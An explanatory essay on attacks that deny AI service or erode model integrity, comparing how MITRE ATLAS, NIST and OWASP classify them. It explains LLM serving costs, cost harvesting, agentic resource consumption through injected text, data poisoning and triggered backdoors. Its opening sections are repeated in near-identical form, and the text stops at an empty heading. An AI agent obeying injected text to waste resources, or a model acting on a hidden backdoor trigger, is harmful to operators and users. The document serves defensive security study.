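# Denial of service and loss of model integrity as harms to AI systems

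## How an inference endpoint works, and what availability and integrity usually mean

Denial of service and loss of model integrity are two kinds of damage that an attacker can do to an AI system without stealing anything. In denial of AI service, the attacker stops legitimate users from getting timely, usable outputs. In erosion of model integrity, the attacker makes the outputs less accurate and less trusted. MITRE, an American non-profit, lists both as impacts in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A related aim is cost harvesting, or denial of wallet, in which the attacker drives up the victim's computing bill whether or not the service fails.

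The damage an attacker can do depends on how users reach the model. Most people use a model through an inference endpoint, the network address at which a trained model receives inputs and returns outputs. The model may be a classifier, which assigns a label to each input, or a large language model, which writes text. The computation needed to answer a request varies much more for language models than for classifiers, so language models need a longer explanation.

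### From arrival to reply

When someone pastes a contract into a chat window and asks for a summary, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The server checks the caller's account against its rate limits, which cap the requests or tokens the account may use in a given period. The request then needs a place on an accelerator, a chip (usually a GPU) built for neural network arithmetic. If there is no room, the request waits. When job lengths are unknown, servers generally take jobs in order of arrival, as Mitzenmacher and Shahout explain in *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025), a survey of scheduling problems.

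The model processes the request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt. The chip can process the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available at the start, and the phase ends with the first token of the reply. In decoding, the model produces the remaining tokens one at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, samples one, adds it to the text and repeats. Each token depends on the one before it, so adding hardware does not let the chip compute them in parallel. Decoding ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token, which marks the reply as complete, or when the reply reaches a maximum length.

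Users experience the two phases as two delays. Time to first token is the time between the request's arrival and the first piece of output. *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) attributes most of it to prefill, though on a busy server it also includes time spent in the queue. Time per output token is the average time for each token after the first, and it depends on decoding.

Each new token draws on every token before it, through two lists of numbers (a "key" and a "value") that each layer of the model computed for each earlier token. To avoid recomputing them at every step, the server keeps them in accelerator memory, in a store called the KV cache. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the cache's size for the 13-billion-parameter version of OPT, an openly released model, as about 800 KB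 per token (2 vectors × 5,120 numbers × 40 layers × 2 bytes). A request of 2,048 tokens, the most that OPT could handle, therefore needs up to 1.6 GB. On a chip with 40 GB of memory, the model took about 65% and the caches close to 30%, roughly 12 GB, which is enough for seven full-length requests. Contexts can now be far longer (Anthropic's *Models overview* gives one million tokens for its current models), and although newer designs store less per token, memory still limits how many people one chip can serve.

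Serving users one at a time would waste the chip's capacity, because it has to read the entire model from memory to produce each token and does little arithmetic with what it reads. Servers therefore batch requests, so that one reading of the model yields a token for every request in the batch. Early systems formed a fixed batch and waited for all of it to finish, so the places of short requests sat idle until the longest one was done. With continuous batching, described in *GAUSS* (2026), a simulator of model serving, a finished request leaves and a waiting one joins after each token step. Kwon and colleagues found that existing systems also wasted memory. These systems reserved space for the longest possible reply to each request, and only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory held actual token data. Kwon and colleagues' software, vLLM, allocates memory in small blocks as a reply grows, and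 it served two to four times as many requests at the same delay.

Because users share the server, one user's request can slow down another's. Computation usually limits prefill while memory traffic limits decoding, and a single long prompt can saturate a GPU, according to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026). If the server processes a long contract in one pass, other users' partly written replies stall until it finishes. Newer servers split a long prefill into chunks and run them between decoding steps, which spreads out the delay but doesn't remove the work. A long-running request also holds its cache memory until it ends.

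### Why the cost of a request is unknown in advance

On arrival the server can count the tokens in the prompt. It has no such count for the reply, whose length is

L = min{t ≥ 1 : token t is the end-of-sequence token},

and each token is a random draw. The same contract, sent twice, can get a short summary and then a long one. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) measured how far the lengths spread. Its researchers took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and generated 100 replies to each. On average, the 90th-percentile reply to a prompt was 4.62 times as long as the median reply to that same prompt, and the 99th-percentile reply was 10.77 times as long.

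The explanation they offer is neat. If the chance of stopping were the same number p at every step of every reply, the probability that a reply runs past n tokens would be (1 − p)ⁿ, and very long replies would be vanishingly rare. But p differs from one reply to another. A model that has begun a block of structured data, for instance, will hardly ever stop before closing it. Suppose that p varies between replies with a density proportional to p^(α−1) near zero, so that some replies have very small stopping rates. Averaging (1 − p)ⁿ over that density gives, for large n,

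P(L > n) ≈ c · Γ(α) / n^α,

where c and α are positive constants and Γ is the gamma function. This is a power law, under which doubling the length only divides the probability by 2^α. The density near zero is an assumption, and the data support it only indirectly: an exponential distribution, which is what a constant stopping rate implies, fitted 10.7% of the prompts adequately, while a heavy-tailed one called the log-t fitted 93.1%.

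I would not rely heavily on the 10.77 figure, because the 99th percentile of 100 replies depends on one or two of them.

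## How an inference endpoint works, and what availability and integrity usually mean

Denial of service and loss of model integrity are two ways an attacker can harm an AI system without stealing anything from it. In denial of AI service, the attacker stops legitimate users from getting timely, usable outputs. In erosion of model integrity, the attacker makes the outputs less accurate and less trusted. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, lists both as impacts in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A related aim is cost harvesting, or denial of wallet, in which the attacker drives up the victim's computing bill whether or not the service fails.

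How much damage an attacker can do depends on how people access the model. Many people use a model through an inference endpoint, the network address where a trained model receives inputs and returns outputs. The model may be a classifier, which labels each input, or a large language model, which writes text. The resources needed to serve a language model vary much more than those needed to serve a classifier.

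### From arrival to reply

Suppose someone pastes a contract into a chat window and asks for a summary. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the server checks the caller's account against its rate limits, which cap the requests or tokens it may use in a given period. The request then needs a place on an accelerator, a chip (usually a GPU) suited to neural-network arithmetic. If there is no room, it waits. Operators who do not know how long each job will take generally serve jobs in order of arrival, as Mitzenmacher and Shahout explain in *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025), a survey of scheduling problems.

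The model processes the request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt. The chip can process the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available at the start. This phase ends with the first token of the reply. In decoding, the model produces the rest of the reply one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, samples one, adds it to the text and repeats. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip cannot simply compute them in parallel. Decoding ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token, which marks the reply as complete, or when the reply reaches a maximum length.

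Users experience the two phases as two delays. The first, time to first token, runs from the arrival of the request to the first piece of output. *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) attributes most of it to prefill, though on a busy server it also includes time spent in the queue. The second, the average time per output token after the first, depends on decoding.

To generate each new token, a model uses two lists of numbers (a "key" and a "value") that each of its layers computed for every earlier token. The server stores these lists in accelerator memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at every step. In *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) calculated the cache size for the 13-billion-parameter version of OPT, an openly released model. Each token takes 2 vectors × 5,120 numbers ×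 40 layers × 2 bytes, or about 800 KB, so a request of 2,048 tokens, the most that OPT could handle, needs up to 1.6 GB. On a chip with 40 GB of memory, the model itself took about 65% and the caches close to 30%, roughly 12 GB, which is enough for seven full-length requests. Contexts have since grown much longer, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for its current models.

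Serving one user at a time would waste the chip, because it has to read the entire model from memory to produce each token and does little arithmetic with what it reads. Servers therefore batch requests, so that one reading of the model yields a token for every request in the batch. Early systems formed a fixed batch and waited for all of it to finish, which left the places of short requests idle until the longest one was done. With continuous batching, which *GAUSS* (2026) describes, a waiting request can replace a finished one after each token step. Kwon and colleagues found that existing systems reserved memory for the longest possible reply to each request, and that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory held actual token data. Their software, vLLM, allocates memory in small blocks as a reply grows, and it achieved two to four times the throughput at the same delay.

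Because users share the server, one user's request can slow down another's. Computation usually limits prefill while memory traffic limits decoding, and a single long prompt can saturate a GPU, according to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026). If the server processes such a prompt in one go, other users' unfinished replies stall until it is done. Newer servers reduce the stall by splitting a long prefill into chunks and running them between decoding steps. The server still has to do all the work, and a long-running request holds its cache memory until it ends.

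### Why the cost of a request is unknown in advance

On arrival the server can count the tokens in the prompt. It has no such count for the reply, and *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026), a mathematical study, treats this as the more realistic case for anyone designing a scheduler. The length of the reply is

L = min{t ≥ 1 : token t is the end-of-sequence token},

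and each token is a random draw. The same contract, sent twice, can get a short summary and then a long one. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) measured how far the lengths spread. Its researchers took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and generated 100 replies to each. On average, the 90th-percentile reply to a prompt was 4.62 times as long as the median reply to that same prompt, and the 99th-percentile reply was 10.77 times as long.

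The explanation they offer is neat. If the chance of stopping were the same number p at every step of every reply, the probability that a reply runs past n tokens would be (1 − p)ⁿ, and very long replies would be vanishingly rare. But p differs from one reply to another. A model that has begun a block of structured data, for instance, will hardly ever stop before closing it. Suppose that p varies between replies with a density of about c · p^(α−1) near zero, where c and α are positive constants. Averaging (1 − p)ⁿ over that density gives, for large n,

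P(L > n) ≈ c · Γ(α) / n^α,

where Γ is the gamma function. This is a power law, under which doubling the length only divides the probability by 2^α. The density near zero is an assumption, and the data support it indirectly: an exponential distribution, which is roughly what a constant stopping rate implies, fitted 10.7% of the prompts adequately, while a heavy-tailed one called the log-t fitted 93.1%.

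The figure of 10.77 should be treated with some caution because the 99th percentile of 100 replies depends on only one or two of them. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, saw the same pattern on a smaller scale. They ran two small models on mathematics, coding and long-text tasks, and in their six example prompts the longest reply was between two and four times the median. It seems clear that one prompt can produce replies of many lengths, though the spread evidently depends on the task.

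Reasoning models widen the range further because they generate text to work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* puts the number of these reasoning tokens at a few hundred to tens of thousands, billed as output even though the caller never sees them. *ServeGen* (2025) found that in production traffic to one such model, reasoning text averaged up to four times the length of the answer. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, and caps a reply at 128,000 tokens. At those prices, a 1,000-token prompt costs $0.006 with a 100-token reply and about $2.56 with a reply of the maximum length, over 400 times as much.

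Operators can reduce delays by estimating the length of requests in advance. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OUTLETS*, argue that separate prediction models add delay and are often inaccurate, so they took their predictions from a component that some servers already run to draft tokens ahead of the main model. By letting shorter requests go first and spreading the load more evenly, they cut the 99th-percentile delay of short requests by 34.8%. Mitzenmacher and Shahout point out that prediction errors do more harm when a long job is marked as short, because it holds up everything behind it, whereas a short job marked as long delays only itself. An attacker would therefore look for prompts that produce long jobs but are marked as short. Interrupting a long job also adds overhead, because the server must keep the job's cache in accelerator memory, move it to slower memory, or discard it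 and compute it again later.

The operator's server enforces an output cap, which limits how many tokens one request may generate. Generation stops at the cap, even if the answer is incomplete. Callers can also set a lower limit for their own requests. OpenAI distinguishes this limit from its "verbosity" setting, which influences the length of a reply but doesn't set a maximum.

Some providers reserve quota for the longest reply the caller's limit allows. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* gives the example of a request with 4,000 tokens of countable input and a limit of 32,000 output tokens, which takes 36,000 tokens out of the customer's quota at the start. The reply is only 1,000 tokens long. Each output token counts five times for that model, so the request ends up using 9,000 tokens of quota, and the customer gets the rest back. With a limit of 1,250, the same request would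 have reserved only 5,250. Microsoft documents a similar reservation for Databricks, a data platform. A high limit therefore leaves less quota for the customer's other requests, even when the reserved tokens go unused.

### Classifiers, and the exceptions among them

A classifier usually has no such loop. Software scales every picture to the same dimensions and passes it once through the same layers, so a picture of a blank wall takes as many multiplications as one of a crowded street. With text, the amount of computation grows with the length of the input, but the server can measure that length when the input arrives.

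*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down, describes exceptions in which the amount of computation depends on the input. Early-exit networks have extra output points partway through, so an easy input can leave after a few layers while a hard one goes through them all. In networks with sparse activations, many of the intermediate values are zero, and some chips save time and energy by skipping them, so an input that produces few zeros takes more of both. Ordinary GPU code generally does not skip zeros, so the effect largely disappears there. In both kinds of network, the attacker mainly removes a saving, and the time and energy needed to run the full network are a rough upper limit.

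Object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a picture, are more exposed to denial of service. A detector proposes many overlapping candidate boxes, then compares them with one another to discard duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression. In common implementations, the time this step takes grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, because 100 candidates make 4,950 pairs and 10,000 make about 50 million. Developers can limit this work by keeping only the highest-scoring candidates before the comparison starts, much as an output cap limits the work a language model does.

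### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers traditionally sort harms by which of three properties of a system they damage. A system has confidentiality if only authorised people can read its information, integrity if nobody can alter its data or programs without authorisation, and availability if authorised people can use it when they need it. Stealing a copy of a company's model breaks confidentiality, tampering with the model file breaks integrity, and taking the endpoint offline breaks availability.

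A conventional denial-of-service attack floods the target with more traffic than its bandwidth or its table of open connections can handle, often from many hijacked machines at once. Defenders limit the rate of requests, filter out suspicious traffic and keep spare capacity.

An algorithmic-complexity attack needs hardly any traffic, because it relies on a small input that triggers slow code. The standard example is the regular expression, a pattern that programs use to search or check text. Many programs try one way of dividing the text among the parts of the pattern and, if that fails, back up and try another. If the pattern has one repetition inside another, there are 2^(n−1) ways to divide a run of n characters. A text that almost matches can force the program to try them all, which takes about 537 million attempts for a run of 30 characters.

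Gu and colleagues regard attacks on a model's running time as related to attacks that exploit bad regular expressions. In both, a single well-formed request of ordinary size causes disproportionate computation, so it gets past filters that count requests or measure their size. Researchers usually measure the effect by the amplification factor, which is the work, delay or energy that an attack input causes, divided by that of comparable ordinary inputs. The analogy is limited because the worst case of a bad regular expression can be proved from the code, whereas researchers mostly find computationally demanding inputs to neural networks by searching, without showing that nothing worse exists. The computation needed to generate text also grows only in proportion to the number of steps, so an attacker must increase the number of steps.

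These causes can look alike from outside, but Anthropic's *Errors* lists separate codes for an account that has hit its own rate limit (429), a service overloaded by traffic from all users (529) and a request that timed out (504). When the server streams a reply piece by piece, an error can occur after it has sent the code for success. When this happens, a log that records only the first code will count the failed request as a success.

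The ordinary tools for checking integrity are the cryptographic hash and the digital signature. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single bit of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. A user who downloads a model can compute its hash and compare it with the one the publisher announced. An attacker who can replace both the file and the announcement defeats this check, so careful publishers also sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

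A valid signature shows that the file is the one the publisher signed, but the model in it may still be faulty because of damage done earlier, in training. Developers train a model by running it on many examples, measuring its errors and adjusting its parameters little by little to reduce them. They then check its held-out accuracy, the share of correct outputs on test examples that they did not use in training. Data poisoning means corrupting the training data to change how the trained model behaves. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to raise the error rate on all inputs, and a good held-out test might reveal it.

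A backdoor is harder to notice. It is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small patch in a picture. The model handles test examples without the trigger normally, so its held-out accuracy can still be high.

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate how each change to an input would affect the result. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe the responses and how long they take. Someone with an account at a commercial endpoint normally has black-box access. Anyone who downloads an openly released model has white-box access to it, and can test attacks on that copy before sending them to an endpoint that runs the same model.

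## What counts as denial of service or loss of model integrity

Security organisations classify some attacks on AI systems differently because they use different criteria. MITRE sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, NIST, the American standards agency, by the security property they violate, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, by the weakness that lets them succeed. These differences matter most when a model responds quickly but gives bad answers.

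### MITRE's categories

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) gives each kind of attack a name, a number and a short description. Some names that now contain "AI" used to contain "ML", as in the older copy kept by CIRCL, an incident-response centre in Luxembourg.

MITRE's Denial of AI Service technique (AML.T0029) covers attackers who degrade or shut down an AI system by flooding it with requests or by crafting inputs that need large amounts of useless computation. MITRE says AI systems are attractive targets because they often depend on expensive specialised hardware that is easy to overload.

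In Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031), the attacker uses adversarial data to lower a model's performance, so that people lose confidence in it over time. Adversarial data are inputs altered to produce a particular effect, such as a picture that a person still recognises but a classifier mislabels. The victim loses time and money trying to fix the system, and loses more if staff have to do its work by hand.

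A single mistake by a model is not erosion in this sense. A spammer who rewords a message to get it past a filter wants that message delivered, and MITRE lists such attacks separately, under Evade AI Model. If thousands of spammers do this and an office stops trusting its filter, the damage looks like erosion even though nobody intended it.

Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) means pushing a service past its normal load to raise the victim's costs. In March 2026 MITRE added three subdivisions:

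- Excessive Queries are large numbers of ordinary requests.
- Resource-Intensive Queries are fewer requests that each need a lot of computation, for example because they demand very long outputs. MITRE warns that these may be harder to detect and limit than a flood.
- Agentic Resource Consumption targets AI agents, which are systems in which a model carries out tasks by calling other software. The attacker supplies text that leads the agent to make needless tool calls or to keep giving itself new tasks.

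MITRE distinguishes cost harvesting from resource hijacking, in which attackers use the victim's computing power for their own purposes. A thief who runs a private chatbot on a stolen account may leave the owner with the same bill as cost harvesting would, but only as a side effect.

Cost harvesting works only if someone other than the attacker pays. People who send expensive prompts from their own accounts at a commercial endpoint pay for them, but a company with a free chatbot on its website pays for whatever visitors ask. With Claude Opus 5.5, 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cost the company about $60 if the replies were short and about $25,600 if they were as long as possible.

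The operator's settings influence whether an attack like this is expensive or disruptive. If the number of chips is fixed, extra work lengthens the queue. If software rents more chips as demand rises, users may notice nothing while the bill grows. If the operator has set a spending limit, the service may stop when the bill reaches it. MITRE includes delays and outages among the possible results of cost harvesting, so the category overlaps with Denial of AI Service. The two differ mainly in the attacker's purpose, which an operator usually can't tell from a log.

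Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046) uses up analysts' time rather than computing power. The attacker sends inputs that make a detector raise many more alarms for analysts to review. Suppose a bank's fraud detector raises 400 alerts a day and its staff can review 500. If an attacker's transactions add 600 alerts, the staff can review only half of the total. If they pick alerts at random, they will miss about half of the genuine frauds the detector flagged, even though it runs as fast as before. MITRE extends the category to AI agents whose actions need human approval, since an attacker can overwhelm the reviewers with trivial requests.

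In Erode Dataset Integrity (AML.T0059), an attacker corrupts part of a dataset so that people trust it less and waste effort correcting it. This can do harm even if nobody trains a model on the data. For example, a hospital would lose time if it had to recheck a public collection of labelled scans.

### What the maturity labels mean

MITRE also gives each technique a maturity label, which indicates how much evidence there is of its use. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives the definitions, which date from September 2025:

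- "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise (a friendly attack meant to test defences) or in a demonstration on a realistic system.
- "Realized" means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets defenders sort the catalogue by these labels when deciding which threats to address first. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, so the labels may change quickly.

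In the July 2026 data, MITRE labels erosion of model integrity "Realized". Denial of AI service and erosion of dataset integrity are "Demonstrated", while cost harvesting, its three subdivisions and chaff data are all "Feasible". The labels are based on evidence about a technique's use against AI systems, not on how often an attack happens or how much damage it does. A single real incident is enough for "Realized", the top label, so a gradual loss of trust can rank above flooding, even though flooding is one of the oldest attacks on the internet.

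The labels also depend on how MITRE divides up the techniques. An expensive prompt falls under a "Demonstrated" category if the attacker wants to disrupt the service, but under cost harvesting, which is labeled "Feasible", if the attacker wants to run up the bill. Training Data Poisoning is "Realized", but Poison AI Model is "Demonstrated", even though its description includes training a model on poisoned data. The "Feasible" label is a poor reason to dismiss cost harvesting, since the same requests could appear under another heading.

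### NIST's definitions and the dispute over poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, starts from the traditional security properties. It defines an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that disrupts other users' "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. It defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system fail at its intended objectives and produce predictions that suit the attacker. Both definitions are for predictive AI, such as classifiers, but the index uses the same headings for generative AI.

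The first definition covers more than delays and outages. It includes energy-latency attacks, in which an attacker can cause delays or outages by sending the model queries that take unusual amounts of time or energy to process. But Vassilev and colleagues also class indiscriminate poisoning as an attack on availability, reasoning that it can degrade an entire model enough to "effectively prevent its use".

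One example is an attack on spam filters that learn from the mail they receive. The attacker sends spam containing long runs of words that are common in legitimate mail. After training on these messages, the filter starts marking legitimate mail as spam. The filter still runs at full speed, but an office that keeps finding invoices in the spam folder will probably switch it off.

MITRE's entry names suggest the opposite choice, since they put a fall in performance under integrity. The entries themselves differ less sharply from the NIST taxonomy. The description of Erode AI Model Integrity mentions adversarial inputs but not poisoning. MITRE covers poisoning in separate entries, which include a general loss of performance among its possible effects, and also lists poisoning the target model as a way to prepare an attack. A full MITRE account of the spam-filter attack would therefore probably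 list poisoning as the method and eroded integrity as the damage, while the NIST taxonomy uses one term, availability poisoning, for both.

A simple formula helps to explain the choice. Suppose users send λ requests a minute, the server answers a fraction t of them in time, and a fraction u of those answers are good enough to use. The number of usable answers per minute is then

G = λ · t · u.

This is the service's goodput, if "useful" includes being correct. With 100 requests a minute, users get 50 usable answers if half the requests time out and the rest are fine. They also get 50 if every reply arrives on time but half are wrong. It makes sense to call both cases attacks on availability if only G matters, and to call the first denial and the second erosion if it matters whether t or u has fallen.

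It often does matter to users. They can see when a request has timed out and try again or ask someone else. But a wrong answer may look just like a right one, so they might have to check all 100 replies to find the 50 good ones. The operator would also look in different places, because a latency chart shows a fall in t but not a fall in u.

The NIST grouping also helps in deciding how to test a model, because it separates two kinds of poisoning that could both be called "loss of integrity". Indiscriminate poisoning affects so many inputs that it usually shows up in standard measures such as accuracy. Targeted poisoning changes the results for a few chosen inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues call it "notoriously challenging to defend against".

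It is sometimes unclear whether an attack counts as denial of service or loss of integrity. Vassilev and colleagues classify one attack on intrusion detectors in industrial plants as an availability attack. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with gradual changes in its signals. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later misses a real attack. Because the attacker intended this specific mistake, the attack seems to fit the definition of an integrity violation at least as well as that of an availability attack.

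It is also unclear how inaccurate a model has to be before it is effectively unavailable. Suppose a right answer saves the user an amount v, a wrong one costs an amount c, and the user can't tell which is which. The model is worth using only if u · v > (1 − u) · c, or

u > c / (v + c).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model is worth using as long as it is right more than half the time. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the model has to be right more than 90% of the time. A fall in accuracy from 93% to 89% would leave the model worth using in the first case, but in the second people would be better off without it.

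### OWASP's wider category

OWASP's 2023 list of risks for applications built on language models had an entry called Model Denial of Service. The 2025 edition replaced it with a broader entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which covers applications that let users run excessive and uncontrolled inferences. OWASP lists denial of service, financial loss and theft of the model as possible results.

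The entry gives seven examples. Four involve overload or cost: floods of inputs of varying length, denial of wallet, repeated inputs that are too long for the model's context, and queries that need unusual amounts of computation. The other three involve theft. In two, the attacker asks the model many questions and uses the answers to build a copy. In the third, the attacker uses a side channel, inferring information about the model's parameters or architecture from the system's incidental behaviour.

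Grouping theft with overload is convenient for a developer because a competitor copying a model and a vandal trying to overload it may both need to send very large numbers of requests, so a rate limit hinders both. The grouping is less helpful for counting attacks, because a report of "unbounded consumption" could refer to an outage, a bill or a stolen model. Some of the remedies OWASP recommends also apply to only one kind of harm. For example, watermarking outputs helps to detect unauthorised use but doesn't reduce the load on a server.

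Unbounded consumption, OWASP's weakness, can cause harm without an attacker. If a customer's faulty program repeatedly sends the same request, the provider may face the same queue or bill as in a deliberate flood. MITRE's categories all involve an adversary, and Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude failures caused by design flaws alone. An operator who sees a sudden rise in token use can therefore identify unbounded consumption immediately, but needs evidence of intent before calling it denial of AI service.

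OWASP has no single category for eroded integrity. An attack that makes answers worse may fall under Prompt Injection, in which prompts change a model's behaviour in unintended ways, or under Data and Model Poisoning. Misinformation covers false outputs, whether deliberate or not.

### Six cases

The table applies the three schemes to six cases. Some placements, particularly in the last three rows, are matters of interpretation because the definitions don't mention every case.

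| Case | MITRE | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood of ordinary requests | Denial of AI Service, or Cost Harvesting if the aim is to raise costs | An availability breakdown in effect, though probably a matter for conventional taxonomies | Unbounded Consumption |
| One very expensive prompt | Denial of AI Service or Cost Harvesting, depending on the aim | Availability breakdown (energy-latency attack) | Unbounded Consumption |
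| A large bill with no slowdown | Cost Harvesting | No clear place | Unbounded Consumption (denial of wallet) |
| A wave of false refusals | Closest to Erode AI Model Integrity | Availability breakdown if general, integrity violation if the attacker chose what the model refuses | Prompt Injection or Data and Model Poisoning, depending on the cause |
| Gibberish output | Closest to Erode AI Model Integrity | Availability breakdown if general, integrity violation if it needs a trigger | Prompt Injection or Data and Model Poisoning, depending on the cause |
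| A small general fall in accuracy | Erode AI Model Integrity | Availability poisoning if corrupted training data caused it | Data and Model Poisoning, if that is the cause |

A flood of ordinary requests is hard to place in the NIST taxonomy because it disrupts timely access but needn't involve anything specific to machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to conventional security taxonomies. The flood probably belongs in those, unlike a prompt that exploits the way a model computes.

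A single prompt that requires a lot of computation is unlikely to stop a large service, since the operator has many chips and an output cap limits the length of the reply. It could noticeably delay other users of a small server. The third case, the large bill, has no clear place in the NIST taxonomy. Energy-latency attacks can raise energy use, but Vassilev and colleagues define them as availability attacks, and in this case everyone still gets timely and reliable access.

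False refusals are harder to classify. If a model starts declining harmless requests, such as questions about a medicine's side effects, users get nothing they can use. But each refusal is short and takes little compute, so it doesn't match the floods of requests and heavy computation in MITRE's description of Denial of AI Service. If denial means stopping legitimate users from getting timely, usable outputs, then widespread false refusals count as denial, regardless of server load. The same applies to a model that answers everyone in gibberish.

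Refusals and gibberish can also damage trust, so one attack can cause both denial of service and erosion of model integrity. If the model produces gibberish only when an input contains a trigger, most users will see nothing wrong. Vassilev and colleagues would call this a backdoor, which they classify under integrity, but the service is still unusable for users whose inputs contain the trigger.

A small fall in accuracy is the clearest case of erosion. A model whose accuracy drops from 94% to 92% is usually still worth having, so calling it unavailable would be misleading. The NIST taxonomy can lead to that label if poisoning caused the drop, because it classes indiscriminate poisoning as an availability attack. But the reason for this, that the attack effectively prevents the model's use, applies poorly when people can still use it.

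### Comparison with conventional failures

Denial of AI service resembles a conventional denial-of-service attack. Erosion of model integrity resembles tampering with files or records, but much less closely, as the next table suggests.

| | Conventional denial of service | Denial of AI service | Conventional tampering | Erosion of model integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhausted or object altered | Bandwidth, open connections or processor time | Accelerator time, KV cache or token quota | The contents of a file or database | Training data or parameters, or sometimes only the inputs |
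| Visible sign | Timeouts and error messages | The same, plus long waits for the first token, stalled replies, refusals or gibberish | A changed hash or an unexplained edit | More mistakes, complaints and manual corrections |
| Who bears the loss | The operator and its users | The operator, its users and whoever pays for the computation | The owner of the data and people who rely on it | People who act on wrong answers, and the organisation that has to correct them |
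| How to verify it | Test connections and traffic logs | Test prompts, with checks on delay, token counts and content | A comparison with a trusted hash, signature or backup | Test examples with known answers |
| How to repair it | Filter traffic and add capacity | The same, plus limits on tokens and the removal of expensive requests | Restore a clean copy | Block the harmful inputs, or retrain or replace the model |

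A few prompts that need a lot of computation may not cause a surge in traffic, so the operator also has to measure tokens or computing time per request. Many automatic checks only test whether an endpoint returns a success code. A model that writes gibberish or refuses everything would pass these checks, so the operator would have to read the replies, or have software check them, to notice the failure.

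Security teams usually organise their defences around particular objects, such as files and network connections. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures, does this by linking attacks to the digital objects they affect. Its *Denial of AI Service* page lists no objects yet and asks readers to contribute. Rate limits and output caps clearly apply to this attack, so the empty list suggests that MITRE has done less to connect the attack to conventional defences than to define it.

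The financial loss from a cost-harvesting attack may fall on someone other than the company that runs the chips. If a shop builds a chatbot on another company's endpoint, the shop pays for the tokens, and the endpoint's owner might even earn more during the attack. A similar problem already existed in ordinary cloud computing, where a website that automatically rents more servers can survive a flood of requests but leave its owner with a large bill. Chaff data also has a precedent, in attacks that bury security staff in false alarms. Measuring uptime would not reveal cost harvesting or chaff data.

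When an attack erodes a model's integrity, the people who act on its wrong answers are often harmed first, before the operator knows anything has happened. For example, a clerk may reject valid insurance claims for weeks because a model marked them as fraudulent. MITRE's description of erosion focuses on harm to the victim organisation. MITRE covers harm to users in a separate category, External Harms, so a full account of an attack would need both categories.

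Repair also depends on what the attacker changed. After an overload, the service recovers once the harmful requests stop and the queue clears, although customers may have left in the meantime. Adversarial inputs sent to a finished model don't change its parameters either, so its accuracy on ordinary inputs should be the same as before. There is no damaged file to restore or to detect with conventional integrity checks, but people may still avoid the model after seeing it fail.

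Poisoned training data is more troublesome because it alters the model's parameters. MITRE notes that the resulting behaviour may persist after the data is no longer accessible. Deleting the bad examples protects the next model but doesn't repair the current one, so the developer has to retrain it, correct it with further training, or restore a version from before the attack, if one exists.

A model file can have a valid hash and still behave badly. If an attacker adds thousands of mislabelled examples to a dataset and the developer trains on it without noticing, the model is already less accurate than it should be when the developer hashes and signs it. A user's hash check will still succeed, because nobody has altered the file since.

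Hashing the dataset can reveal the extra examples only if the developer takes the hash before the attack. A later hash would just confirm that the poisoned version is intact. Vassilev and colleagues mention protecting datasets with integrity checks after developers have removed suspicious examples, which is the sensible order. To detect the damage in the finished model, the developer would need to measure its accuracy on clean test data and compare it with an earlier version's accuracy or a reasonable expectation. That comparison may mislead if the attacker has also corrupted the test examples.

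A hash can also fail to match when the model is fine. If someone saves the same parameters in a different file format, the hash changes, but the model's answers may stay the same. A hash also detects changes only in the parts of the model it covers. In July 2026 MITRE added a technique called Modify Prompt Construction Logic, in which the attacker changes the templates or instructions packaged with a model but not the parameters. A hash of the parameters would still match, although the model's outputs could be very different. A hash of the whole package would reveal the change if the attacker made it after the publisher computed the hash.

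## What theory says about overload and corrupted training data

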